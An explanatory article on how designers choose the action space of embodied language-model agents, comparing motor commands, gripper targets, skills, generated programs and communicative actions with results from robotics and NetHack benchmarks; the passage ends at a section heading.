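# Designing the action space of embodied language-model agents: primitive actions, skills, messages and questions to users

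## What an embodied agent's action space contains

An embodied language-model agent is a system in which a language model perceives and acts through a robot or a simulated body. The model only produces text or similar tokens. To move anything, it chooses an action from a designer's list, and other software turns that choice into movement. This list is the agent's action space. It may include small gripper movements, whole skills such as picking up a mug, messages to other robots, and questions to a person. If the list has no action for asking questions, the agent cannot ask its user which mug they meant, however capable the model is. The available actions also limit how detailed a log of the model's decisions can be.

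Researchers assembled the main components of this action space in 2021 and 2022. In SayCan, the system from *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022), a language model chooses one skill after another from a list of 551 for a kitchen robot, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang et al., 2022), published later that year, the model instead writes short Python programs that call perception and movement functions and can loop or branch on the results. Conversation with a person came from separate research. *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason et al., 2021) contains over 3,000 recorded sessions in which one person, the Commander, knew the household chore, while another, the Follower, steered a simulated body and could ask about the chore in typed chat. *DialFRED* (Gao, Gao et al., 2022) then gave a software agent the same choice between acting and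 asking, along with 53,000 questions and answers from human annotators as training data.

### The agent loop

A user tells a household robot, "Bring me the mug." The robot has one arm on a wheeled base. Two mugs stand on the kitchen counter, and a third may be in a closed cupboard. A second robot is working elsewhere in the house. The user is in the next room and can answer a question.

On each turn, the harness (the software around the model) collects an observation, which can be a camera image, a text description of the room, or both. The model reads the observation with the instruction and the history of the run, then returns an action. A controller carries out the action, and the harness includes a report of what happened in the next observation. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such agents, defines the model's part as a policy π(aₜ | L, hₜ), the probability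 of action aₜ given the instruction L and the history hₜ of earlier actions and images. Its harness also lets the model return several actions at once, and the agent replans if one of them fails or is invalid.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents*, a survey by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes how the controller translates the model's action aₖ into a control signal u(t). The signal consists of joint positions, velocities or torques, and runs from the decision at tₖ until the next one at tₖ₊₁. According to the survey, an action is possible only if the arm can reach the target without a collision, the motion stays within the motors' limits and a safety bound, and the whole action fits the time available. If the mug is behind a shut cupboard door, the model can still output `pick(mug_3)`, but the arm can't execute it. After the action, the system must judge whether it worked and whether to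 continue, retry, replan or give up. Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues analysed, only 3 explicitly test this judgement.

### One errand at five levels

The robot's motors accept joint positions, velocities or torques, and they need new values tens of times a second. Written as motor commands, "bring me the mug" is a long table of numbers with no reference to the mug. A seven-joint arm that takes thirty commands a second needs 8,400 numbers for a forty-second errand, not including those for the wheels.

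A designer can instead have the model output a target position for the gripper and use inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that reach it. The errand becomes a series of lines such as `move_gripper(x=0.42, y=-0.10, z=0.15)` and `close_gripper()`. Yang and colleagues use this kind of command for their arm tasks, with three numbers for position, three for rotation, and one that opens or closes the gripper. They divide each position axis into 100 values and each rotation axis into 120, which still leaves about 3.5 trillion possible commands at each step. They also give the model numbered detection boxes and estimated object positions so that it doesn't have to judge distances from the image alone.

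A vision-language-action policy can do this job in place of a general language model. It is a network trained to take camera images and an instruction and return robot movements directly. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *RT-2*. They took models pretrained on web images and text, trained them further on a mixture of that material and robot demonstrations, and wrote each movement as a string of integers. Six of the integers give the gripper's displacement and rotation, one gives its opening, and one ends the episode. Their largest model, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three such strings a second, which is slow for a moving arm. Newer policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future controls, at each call. The robot executes a fixed number of these controls before it calls the policy again, as *Act on the Low Frequencies* (2026) describes.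 *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that chunking is now standard for handling objects, while most navigation policies still predict one step at a time.

Such a policy may be the whole agent or only its lower half. In the designs that Kadam and Parsa call hierarchical, a high-level model emits an intermediate result z, and a separately trained policy turns z into movement:

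π(movements | observations) = π_low(movements | current image, robot state, z) · π_high(z | images so far, instruction)

The intermediate action z may be a phrase such as "pick up the blue mug", a path drawn on the image, or a picture of the goal. The possible values of z are the high-level model's action space. *OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on agents for the video game Minecraft, treats the single-network design as the limiting case in which the intermediate action and the executable action are the same.

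A skill is one call that runs many small movements until a stopping condition holds. With skills, the errand shrinks to four lines: `navigate(counter)`, `pick(mug_2)`, `navigate(user)`, `hand_over()`. These calls depend on a detector outside the model having already found and numbered the mugs. If the detector has mistaken a bowl for a mug, the model chooses among wrong names. An agent can also point to an object instead of naming it. In TEACh, the Follower marks a spot in its camera view, and the simulator looks for a suitable object within a few pixels of it. Wang and colleagues offer actions that pair a verb with image coordinates.

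Ahn and colleagues address a different problem in SayCan, that a skill can suit the instruction but fail in the robot's current situation. For every skill, the language model estimates how likely the skill's description is as the next step for the instruction, and a trained value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the current state. SayCan multiplies the two probabilities, and the robot runs the skill with the highest product. In an empty hallway, "pick up the mug" may score well with the language model, but the value function gives it a low probability, so the robot runs "find a mug" instead.

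Two agents with identical lists of skills may implement those skills very differently. In *PARTNR*, a benchmark in which two agents share household tasks, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) ran the same planner with oracle skills, which use hidden simulator information to eliminate motor errors, and with learned skills, which sometimes fail. With the learned skills, the success rate fell from 73% to 57%, and episodes took about twice as many simulation steps.

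The designer may go further and offer one call for the whole task, `bring_mug(user)`. The code inside the call then decides which mug to fetch, perhaps always the nearest one. The model never faces the ambiguity, so the run cannot show whether the model would have noticed it. In a related criticism, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CaP-X* that the hand-tuned functions in early work on robot programs simplified the tasks so much that readers cannot tell the agent's contribution from the designer's.

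Finally, the model can write a program that combines calls:

```
mugs = detect("mug")
if len(mugs) > 1:
    reply = ask_user("Which mug do you mean?")
    mugs = [m for m in mugs if matches(m, reply)]
navigate(mugs[0])
pick(mugs[0])
navigate(user)
hand_over()
```

A program can use actions from any of the other levels and make movement depend on perception. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the robot puts down an apple when an orange comes into view. A program can do this with one loop, whereas a planner with a fixed set of skills can do it only if someone has built that exact skill. But the model must commit to its decisions early. In the environment of Fu and colleagues, the model writes a program each turn and the environment runs it to completion, so the robot can react during the run only in ways the model has already written. Generated code also needs checking, and Liang and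 colleagues refuse to run programs that contain import statements, special variable names, or calls that would execute further code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes successors that compile the program into a more constrained controller, and one programming interface whose execution trace can be inspected.

### Where "low-level" begins

Researchers use "low-level" for quite different parts of this range.

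| Source | What the authors call low-level | What sits above it |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A seven-number gripper command, or "move forward 0.1 m" | Skills such as "pick up" and "find an apple" |
| Fu and colleagues | Calls to an inverse-kinematics solver and to a program that outlines a named object in the image | Human-written functions that bundle such calls |
| Chang and colleagues | Skills such as Navigate and PickObject | The language model that selects among them |

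Picking up an object is thus a high-level action in EmbodiedBench and a low-level skill in PARTNR. Yang and colleagues report that models do badly at low-level control with gripper commands, but this is not evidence about an agent whose lowest-level actions are Navigate and PickObject. The term "primitive action" can mislead in the same way unless it is tied to a setup, where it means the smallest action the designer offers the model. In Yang and colleagues' arm tasks, that is one gripper command. In the stripped-down tests of Fu and colleagues, it is a library call, and the solver behind the call may already check for collisions and reach. In PARTNR, it is a skill.

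### Skills as options

The standard formal account of a skill is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* by three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the option may start. π is the internal policy, which gives the probability of each primitive action in each state. β is the stopping function, which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching a given state. For `pick(mug_2)`, the set I could contain the states in which the mug is within reach and the gripper is empty; π would approach, grasp and lift the mug; and β would equal 1 once the mug is in the air or has slipped out of reach.

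Ending an option after a time limit requires a small extension to the definition, because the state of the kitchen does not include how long the robot has been trying. Sutton and colleagues therefore also let π and β depend on everything that has happened since the option began. A primitive action also counts as an option, one that always ends after exactly one step, so a designer can put `close_gripper()` and `pick(mug_2)` on one list and let the model choose between them in the same way.

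Once the list holds skills, decisions come at uneven intervals. An ordinary Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice, has one decision per tick of the clock. With options the model decides at time t, the option runs for k ticks, and the next decision falls at t + k, where k depends on the option and on how the world responds. If a tick lasts a tenth of a second, `navigate(counter)` might take 150 ticks and `pick(mug_2)` 40, where a primitive action takes one. Sutton and colleagues prove that choosing among a fixed set of options, and running each to its end, yields a semi-Markov decision process. In such a process every choice leads to a next state and also to a duration, which may vary from one occasion to the next. The duration enters into what a choice is worth. An option that starts in state s, collects reward r and ends in state s′ after k ticks has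 the value

E[r + γᵏ V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of the state it reaches and γ, a number below 1, discounts each tick of delay. With γ = 0.9, an end state worth 1 counts for 0.9 after one tick and for about 0.35 after ten.

The model chooses no actions during the 150-tick drive to the counter. If the second robot carries `mug_2` away in that time, that information reaches the model only when `navigate(counter)` returns, unless the designer has written a check into the termination condition β. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill library for the dungeon game NetHack that includes such checks. A skill stops when it has finished its task or when something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health. But the library doesn't restrict the initiation set I, so the model may call any skill at any time, and an unsuitable call becomes apparent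 only when it runs. SayCan's value function can be read as a softer version of I, since it makes the model unlikely to start a skill that has little chance of success but doesn't forbid it.

Uneven intervals also matter for reconstructing what an agent did. Sutton and colleagues point out that the options for picking an object up and for putting it down may call for different movements in the same intermediate state. A single camera frame of the gripper around `mug_2`, just above the counter, does not show which option is running. Explaining the next movement requires the name of the active skill and, if the skill has a time limit, its start time.

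Sutton and colleagues tested skills, which they call options, in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each option walked to a hallway. When the goal was in a hallway, a planner using these options had a good estimate of every cell's value after two rounds of calculation, while a planner using one-cell moves still had no estimate for most cells. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never finish the task because they end only in hallways. In theory, then, adding skills to a complete set of primitive actions doesn't change the best achievable result, but removing the primitives may lower it. This assumes a perfect planner. A language model with a limited number of steps is far from one, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does better with skills, primitives or both.

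### Physical, sensing and communicative actions

Actions differ in what they change as well as in how much they do. `pick(mug_2)` changes the scene. `ask_user("Which mug do you mean?")` leaves the scene alone and changes what a person knows, which makes it a communicative action. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, write the action space of each agent as the union of the two sets:

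A = A_phys ∪ A_com

For the household robot, A_phys might contain `navigate`, `pick`, `place`, `open` and `look`, and A_com might contain `tell(robot_2, text)` and `ask_user(text)`. At each turn the model picks one action from the combined set, so it can't ask a question and move in the same turn.

A sensing action changes the information available to the agent. Sensing actions have no separate set in the union, partly because many physical actions also provide information. Opening the cupboard moves a door and also shows whether there is a third mug. Tilting the camera moves the robot's body only to change the view. Other sensing calls, such as the one that outlines a named object in an image, move nothing. A designer can list these calls alongside the physical actions or have the harness run them before every turn. If the harness runs them, the model no longer chooses them, so a record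 of its choices will not show that any sensing took place.

Action spaces differ in how much they let an agent communicate. In TEACh, Padmakumar and colleagues let the Follower type anything, and *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) still tests agents on TEACh with physical actions in one channel and free text in the other. Gao and colleagues allow their agent three kinds of question: where an object is, what it looks like, and which way to turn. In their example, an agent facing two knives on a table asks what the knife looks like, learns that it is yellow, and picks it up. Liang and colleagues add only `say(text)`, which the robot can use to explain why it stopped. In PARTNR, the robot's actions include ExploreRoom, Navigate, Wait and Done, but none for sending messages, so when separate models control the two agents, each has to infer what its partner is doing from the partner's behaviour.

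Communication also takes time. In the model of Seo and colleagues, sending a message takes a step that the agent could have spent on a physical action, and the other agents receive the message one step later. When an agent asks the user a question, it normally also has to wait for the reply, for a time that depends on the person. If the user has left the house, `ask_user` may never return, so it needs a time limit, as `pick(mug_2)` does.

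## Choosing how much each action does

The household robot can fetch the mug with four skill calls or several dozen gripper commands. With four calls, the model makes fewer decisions, so the robot waits less and the user pays for fewer tokens. The search is also easier, because ten skills allow 10,000 sequences of four calls, whereas a single gripper command in EmbodiedBench has about 3.5 trillion possible values.

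The drawback of skills is that the robot can do only what their programmer foresaw. If `pick` always grasps from above, the model can't make the gripper approach from the side to reach a mug on a low shelf. If `pick` estimates the height of glass mugs incorrectly, every agent that calls it will miss them.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou et al., 2026) compared the two sizes of action using the same four models on five tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. In one condition, the model chose every fingertip target and gripper opening itself. In the other, it called tools that coding models had written beforehand, and a single call could cover the approach, grasp, transfer, placement and retreat. With the tools, average success rose from 18% to 53%. Three of the four models also finished 1.3 to 1.5 times faster and produced 1.5 to 1.7 times fewer output tokens,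 while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's time and token use barely changed.

Some of that gain came from the content of the tools rather than their size. In the block-swapping task, the tools included a ready-made procedure for placing a block on a pad, and success rose from 0% to 95%. Without that task, average success still rose from 22.5% to 42.5%, though each model had only five attempts per task. Folding clothes worked slightly more often with fingertip commands, succeeding in 4 of 20 attempts compared with 3 of 20 with the tools.

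### Model speed and control speed

A model call takes seconds. In *Claude plays robotics*, a set of tests at the AI company Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that a typical turn with one or two images took 5 to 15 seconds without extended reasoning, and usually 15 to 60 seconds with high reasoning settings. They estimate that keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models they tested managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so a robot that started to tip over would hit the floor before the next command arrived.

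An arm bolted to a table can hold still while the model thinks, so the delay mostly just slows the task. But when a mug starts to slip, the fingers have to tighten within a fraction of a second. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) cites this need for fast sensory feedback as the reason to pair a large model's plans with a small policy that runs on the robot. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) recalls that researchers long cited latency as one reason to use language models only for planning. Isola thinks newer models are weakening the case against giving them full control, but lists slow thinking and limited internet speed among the remaining obstacles.

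Comparing the time per action can mislead when actions differ in size. Fu and colleagues cite about 73 milliseconds per action chunk for π0, a vision-language-action policy, against 7 to 24 seconds for Gemini 3 Pro to write one program. But the program contains an entire manipulation, so they prefer to compare the time for a whole attempt. For stacking one cube on another, an attempt took 13 seconds on average with high-level calls and perfect knowledge of the scene, and 28 seconds with low-level calls and real perception. When the model could revise its program over several turns using descriptions of the scene, an attempt took 114 seconds.

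Even under direct control, where the model has only primitive actions, the designer has to decide how long each action lasts. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose target positions for the gripper in 20 simulated tabletop tasks, each run three times. They varied the number of control steps the arm had to reach each target. Success was 40% with 4 steps, 58% with 8, 43% with 15 and 22% with 30. The model chose much the same targets in every setting. With 4 steps, the arm often ran out of time before reaching the target, and with 30 it moved so slowly that it could use up the episode's step budget.

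They also tried to hide the model's delay by starting each decision while the arm was still carrying out the previous one. The model then had to predict where the arm would be. It did this poorly, and successes fell from 35 to 31 out of 60 runs, a difference small enough to be partly chance.

### Errors along a chain of actions

If an errand needs n actions, each succeeds with probability p regardless of what came before, and any failure ruins the errand, then

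P(success) = pⁿ.

In an invented example, the mug errand takes either sixty primitive choices that each succeed 99% of the time or four skill calls that each succeed 95% of the time. The whole errand then succeeds about 55% of the time with primitives (0.99⁶⁰) and about 81% with skills (0.95⁴), even though a single skill call is five times as likely to fail as a single primitive. Each primitive choice would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time to match the skills. If a model call takes ten seconds, the sixty choices also add ten minutes of waiting, compared with 40 seconds for the four skill calls.

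The formula is wrong for an agent that can see the results of its actions. If the gripper closes beside the mug, the next image shows the mug still on the counter, and the agent can try again. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) measured how often this happens. It used runs of GPT-6 Astra under direct control from 12 benchmarks, in which the model wrote down what each action was meant to achieve. A second copy of the model acted as a judge, using the images to decide whether each action had achieved its goal. On 400 actions that people had also labelled, the judge agreed with their first labels for success 79% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% after the annotators rechecked the disagreements and accepted many of the judge's answers.

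Of the successful episodes, 49.8% contained a failed action, which the product formula treats as impossible. The agent repaired 38.9% of its failures within ten further actions and 57.7% by the end of the episode. If it repaired 57.7% of failures in the invented errand, the sixty-step version would succeed about 78% of the time, almost as often as the version with four skill calls. Episodes with one or two failures still succeeded less often than episodes with none, 40.3% of the time against 75.1%.

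How well an agent recovers from a failed action depends on the kind of error. Du and colleagues found that the agent recovered from most missed grasps but from only about a third of alignment failures, such as a plug that reaches its socket slightly off-centre. More attempts did not eliminate this difference. If the model misjudges a position in the same way each time, a second try tends to fail for the same reason.

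Some errors can't be repaired. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, had nine models control a pair of real robot arms by naming gripper poses, with at most 40 actions per trial. When one of the stronger models scored badly, it had usually done something irreversible, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach.

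The agent must also be able to detect its errors. In the bowl-stacking task of Leet and colleagues, the gripper gave the same reading for a thin bowl wall as for empty air. The five stronger models lifted the bowl to check, and each finished the task in at least 70% of trials. The weaker models often misread the gripper and regrasped bowls they were already holding, and none succeeded in more than 25% of trials.

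A long action gives the agent fewer chances to notice a mistake. Ge and colleagues had two of their models write one program in advance, and the programs succeeded in 24% of episodes. The same models succeeded in 56% when they called the same tools one at a time and looked at the scene after each call. So the gain from larger actions in this study depended on returning control to the model between motions.

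An agent sometimes has nothing worth checking between two movements. Wu and colleagues set up GPT-6 Astra so that it could send several gripper commands at once. It did so about 30% of the time, typically for three-part motions such as approach, grasp and retreat. The success rate rose from 83% to 90%, and the average run shortened from 14.6 minutes to 10.5.

### CaP-X: the same tasks with larger and smaller calls

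Fu and colleagues built CaP-Bench, the benchmark within CaP-X, to measure how much models depend on human-written functions. They tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object between arms. They ran 100 trials of each task at each of several tiers. In the S tiers, the model writes one program and cannot revise it. In the M tiers, it sees what happened and may write another, but the scene is not reset.

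| Tier | Calls available to the model | Information about the scene |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level, written by people | Exact object positions from the simulator |
| S2 | High-level | Perception from camera images |
| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | Perception from camera images |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | Perception from camera images |
| M1 | High-level | As S2, plus printed output and error messages after each turn |
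| M2 | High-level | As M1, plus the current camera image |
| M3 | High-level | As M1, plus a second model's text description of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | As M3 |

In the high-level tiers, one call can return a suitable grasp for "the green cube". In the low-level tiers, the model must outline the cube in the image, convert the outline into points in space, obtain candidate grasps, pick one, and have a solver compute the joint angles.

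For comparison, seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote programs with the same calls. Their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched this in S4. But the researchers had a large advantage because they could run their programs, read the errors and fix them. The simple cube tasks took them less than a day, while peg insertion and the two-arm handover took two to three weeks each. The 88.5% is therefore close to an upper limit for fixed programs and a poor guide to how well a person would do at the first attempt.

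Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1, but only the step from S3 to S2 changes how much each call does. The step from S4 to S3 adds usage examples, and the step from S2 to S1 removes perception errors. Part of the gap also came from low-level programs that crashed before finishing. The results support the claim that models rely on what designers give them, but some of that help came from documentation and perception.

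Most models did better when they could read their program's output and try again (M1). Adding the raw camera image each turn (M2) made them do worse than with text alone. Fu and colleagues suggest this may be because models have little training in reasoning about code and images of physical work together. A text description of the changes (M3) gave the best results of the three. With Gemini 3 Pro, low-level calls plus this kind of feedback (M4) beat high-level calls without a second turn (S2), and could match high-level calls with the same feedback (M3). This last comparison used only one model. It suggests that repeated attempts can make up for much of what a designer's functions provide, but they make runs longer.

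Fu and colleagues argue from these results that high-level calls hide failures of low-level reasoning. An agent that stacks cubes by calling a grasp function has not shown that it could work out a grasp, and its success may not carry over to a robot without that function. High-level calls also rule out some useful behaviour. One low-level program for wiping up a spill first asked a vision model to point at the spill. If that failed, it searched for "stain" and then for "brown liquid". A fixed `find_spill` function would not have let the model adapt the search in this way. However, some failures in S4 came from misunderstanding an unfamiliar library rather than from poor physical reasoning, since almost every model improved once the documentation showed how to use the calls.

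CaP-Agent0 is designed to get the benefits of larger calls without having people write them. It uses low-level calls, text descriptions of what changed, and nine helper functions that a model extracted from successful programs in S3, including one that selects grasps from above. Each turn, it merges nine candidate programs into one. On four of the seven tasks, it matched or beat the programs written by people. The version that drew on three different models succeeded in 98% of cube-stacking trials and 20% of handovers. It failed every peg insertion, which requires fast correction that better organisation of small calls did not provide.

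### Claude plays robotics: results at each level

Berman and colleagues also varied the robot's body. They tested twelve models on a four-legged Unitree Go2, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, a seven-joint arm, and toy problems such as balancing a pendulum. Most tests ran in simulation, with some on a real Go2. Depending on the body, the model could command the motors directly, write a controller in Python, train a controller by trial and error, or steer one that someone else had trained.

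| Body | What the model decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go2 | Each motor command | Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but could not stand it up |
| Go2 | The code of a controller | Three Claude models balanced it for nearly two seconds |
| Go2 | Speed and direction for a trained walking policy | The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 over eleven navigation tasks |
| G1 | Motor commands, controller code or the training of a policy | No model stood it up from the floor |
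| Arm | Each small gripper movement | Between 0% and 5.5% of household tasks completed |
| Arm | Whether to accept, edit or replace a trained policy's movements | Far more tasks completed than with direct control |

For the toy problems and the legged robots, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model chose its next direct command or wrote its code, so those results show what the models could do if they were fast enough. They didn't pause the simulator for the arm.

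On the toy problems, nearly all models did worse when they trained a controller than when they wrote one. Training required them to choose a reward, a network and a schedule, and a poor choice of any one could spoil the result. GPT-5.4 was the exception in TwinFlipper, a new pinball-like game, where it alone consistently trained a competent player.

With a trained walking policy, the models no longer had to keep the robot balanced, but they still had to work out where it was. On the real Go2, every model failed to complete one loop of an office corridor, usually because it misjudged whether it had already turned a corner. In simulation, every model setup improved when Berman and colleagues told it the robot's heading in degrees. Models controlling the arm also had trouble judging position. On ten of the household tasks, Mythos Preview's success under direct control rose from 6% to 32% when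 it could move a cursor over the gripper's camera image and ask what object was at that point and how far away it was. The movements were as small as before, so the gain came from a better sensing action.

That suggests skills also help because a call such as `pick(mug_2)` spares the model from estimating where the mug is, as well as from making many decisions. Wu and colleagues reached a similar view with GPT-6 Astra. The model succeeded in 20% of runs when it had to produce joint angles itself and in 43% when it could use inverse kinematics. Sharper images later raised success from 65% to 83% with no change to the actions, but even then the model's direct estimates of object positions were off by 9 centimetres on average.

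On tasks the arm's trained policy could already do, every model that supervised the policy did worse than the policy alone. Mythos Preview did worse because it overruled the policy too often. On three new tasks that the policy could not do at all, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant share.

Direct control of arms has improved quickly since those tests. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 83.3% of the time on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 28% for the vision-language-action policy π0.5. GPT-6 Astra specified gripper targets and could send short sequences of them. In tests on real arms by Leet and colleagues, the best models earned 45% to 48% of the available points within 40 actions, mostly for partial progress. The studies used different tasks and rules, so the figures do not form a single trend. Huang,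 Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, found that three of four recent models followed instructions almost perfectly while all four scored lower on handling objects, so understanding instructions is no longer the main difficulty at this level.

### Project Fetch: acting by writing code

A program can react faster than the model that wrote it, because it runs without the model. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested how well a model could control a real robot dog by writing programs. In the first phase, in August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball, one with Claude's help and one without. In the second phase, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved its commands.

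Both human teams had finished four of the tasks, including connecting to the dog's camera and to its lidar, a laser distance sensor. The model took under 10 minutes in total on these four, averaged over three trials, while the team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. With a fifth task that only the team with Claude had finished, the totals were about 12 minutes for the model and 264 for that team.

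It then failed to fetch. The dog walked around behind the ball and knocked it toward the start, but with too little control to bring it back. Pushing a ball requires seeing how it veered after the last push and adjusting the next one to match. People could do this with a hand controller after some practice, but neither team managed to write a program for it. A researcher with more robotics experience did write one, so the dog and its software were capable of the task. A program can react fast enough, but whoever writes it must work out the right corrections in advance.

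### Conditions that favour each level

No current language model is suited to issuing individual motor commands to a robot that must balance in real time. A trained policy should handle balance and other fast corrections, while the language model chooses where to go or what to pick up. Individual motor commands are still useful for testing what a model understands about a body, in a simulator that pauses while the model chooses each command.

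Gripper targets suit tasks where the arm can safely wait, no one has written a skill for the object, and the agent can see and undo its mistakes. Between July and October 2026, Leet and colleagues saw the best rate of completed subtasks with these targets rise 4.4-fold and the lowest cost per subtask fall 6.2-fold. These commands need limits on real hardware. In an earlier study that Leet and colleagues describe, researchers stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on real arms after 33 trials because its commands kept damaging equipment. Leet and colleagues' harness limits how far an arm may move in one action.

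Skills make more sense when the same motions recur, a person is waiting, and someone has tested each skill with the objects it will be used on. A designer can check whether the skills or the model's choices are causing an agent's failures by having a person choose from the same list of skills. When Ge and colleagues did this, the person succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes and the best model in 15, so most of the model's failures were avoidable with the skills it had.

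A program suits tasks where the model can specify in advance what to measure and how to respond, such as searching several cupboards or trying a second grasp if the first slips. Fu and colleagues consider programs brittle for pouring and insertion, where the right response depends on continuous contact. They propose that the program manage the task and recovery, while a vision-language-action policy handles those movements.

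How much each action should do also depends on the purpose of the test. Fu and colleagues want researchers to evaluate general-purpose coding agents mainly with low-level calls, so that a designer's functions do not inflate the result. Berman and colleagues warn that safety assessments can make the opposite error and underestimate a model, because one that fails with motor commands may still be able to do a great deal with a competent controller. To find out what the household robot could do in someone's kitchen, an evaluator has to test it with the skills it will have there.

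## Deciding whether the agent keeps primitive actions alongside skills

Suppose the user wants a mug from a closed cupboard, and the household robot has skills for driving, picking up and handing over, but none for opening doors. Under direct control, the missing skill doesn't matter, because the model opens the door and does the rest of the errand with gripper commands, if it is good enough at them. With skills only, the robot can't get the mug, however well the model understands doors. At best, it brings a different mug or reports that it is stuck. Under mixed control, the model can choose a skill or a primitive action at each turn, so the robot can drive to the cupboard with one call, pull the door open with a few dozen gripper commands, and then call `pick(mug_3)`.

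Keeping primitive actions alongside skills might make a language model perform worse, though it wouldn't hurt a perfect planner. On every turn, the model has to decide how large an action to use as well as what to do. It may issue sixty gripper commands for something a skill does in one call, or keep calling a skill that keeps failing.

### CodeHack: one game with three lists of actions

Cupiał and colleagues compared the three designs in NetHack, a turn-based game in which the player searches more than 50 randomly generated dungeon levels for an amulet and carries it back out. Their library, CodeHack, has 78 Python skills, such as `explore`, `fight_melee` and `pickup_armor`. The primitives are the game's own commands, such as stepping east or pressing a letter to select a menu item. All agents had the same game settings, text observations, map memory and prompt template. Only the list of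 available actions and their descriptions changed.

Fourteen models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families played with each list, without any training on the game. GPT-5 played 32 games per list, and each of the others played 64. The main measure, progression, uses records of human games to find how often players who reached the agent's deepest dungeon level went on to win, and does the same for its highest experience level. The agent's score is the higher of the two percentages, or 100% if it wins.

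| Actions available | Progression | Deepest level reached | Tokens per episode | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitives only | 0.69% | 1.19 | 6.72 million | $4.35 |
| Mixed | 1.88% | 2.79 | 3.54 million | $1.36 |
| Skills only | 1.98% | 2.88 | 1.74 million | $0.59 |

Skills nearly tripled progression and cut the cost by 86%, mainly because the agents called the language model about a fifth as often. Most of the average cost comes from GPT-5, whose episodes cost $50.41 with primitives and $6.44 with skills. Without GPT-5, the averages are about $0.80 and $0.14, still a saving of more than 80%. No agent came close to winning, and the best, GPT-5 using only skills, averaged 4.64% progression.

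Mixed control and skills-only control performed almost equally well overall, but the results varied widely between models. Six of the 14 models progressed further with mixed control. Gemma-4-E4B, for example, rose from 1.24% with skills only to 1.78% with both. Gemma3-12B fell from 0.89% to 0.13%, close to the zero it scored with primitives alone, so adding primitives to its choices removed nearly all the benefit of the skills.

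Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning, with the change in game score as the reward. Training increased the average deepest level reached by 0.4 with primitives, 2.7 with skills and 3.2 with mixed control. Mixed control improved most partly because it started at a shallower level than skills alone, and the skills-only agents still finished slightly deeper, at level 5.2 compared with 4.9. Agents with skills also saw more of the game during training, because the budget counted the model's decisions and one skill call can cover many game moves.

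After training, Llama still used primitives for about a third of its calls under mixed control. But in the median game, skills rose from 41% to 78% of calls, largely because the model produced fewer invalid commands.

### What happens when a skill is missing

To test an incomplete library, Cupiał and colleagues divided the 78 skills into five families and removed one family at a time. Gemma-4-31B played 64 games in each condition, with and without primitives. Removing a family generally hurt performance less when the agent had primitives. In both designs, performance dropped most without the exploration and navigation family, which includes the skills for using stairs. An agent with primitives could still walk to the stairs one step at a time, but it didn't do so reliably enough to make up for the missing skills.

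In one GPT-5 game, the agent successfully fell back on primitive actions when it had no suitable skill. It was in a vault, where a guard demanded that it drop its gold, and CodeHack has no skill for dropping gold. The agent called `explore`, which returned without making a move. It eventually used two primitives to drop all 650 gold pieces, but only after opening and cancelling unrelated menus and walking north and back. It then used two more primitives to walk east along the exit corridor, called `explore` again and carried on with skills. Cupiał and colleagues observe that GPT-5 sometimes switches to primitives too late or uses them aimlessly. They chose this game as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries succeed.

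A library can also fail when it has a skill named for the task. In another game, `fight_ranged` reported that the agent had no ranged weapon, although it was carrying a javelin. The agent threw the javelin using primitives, killed the monster, and called `pickup_weapon` to recover its weapons. In both games, the skill's failure was easy to notice because the call used no game moves. CodeHack can send the model a message when that happens.

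NetHack is only a proxy for a robot. The game waits for the model to choose, and a command to step east has no positioning error. The agent can also look up where things are in its map memory. On a robot, falling back to primitives helps only if the model can control the arm well enough to finish the job. The benefit of making fewer model calls is more likely to carry over to robots than the success of the fallback.

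### EmbodiedSkillBench: adding skills to weaker and stronger models

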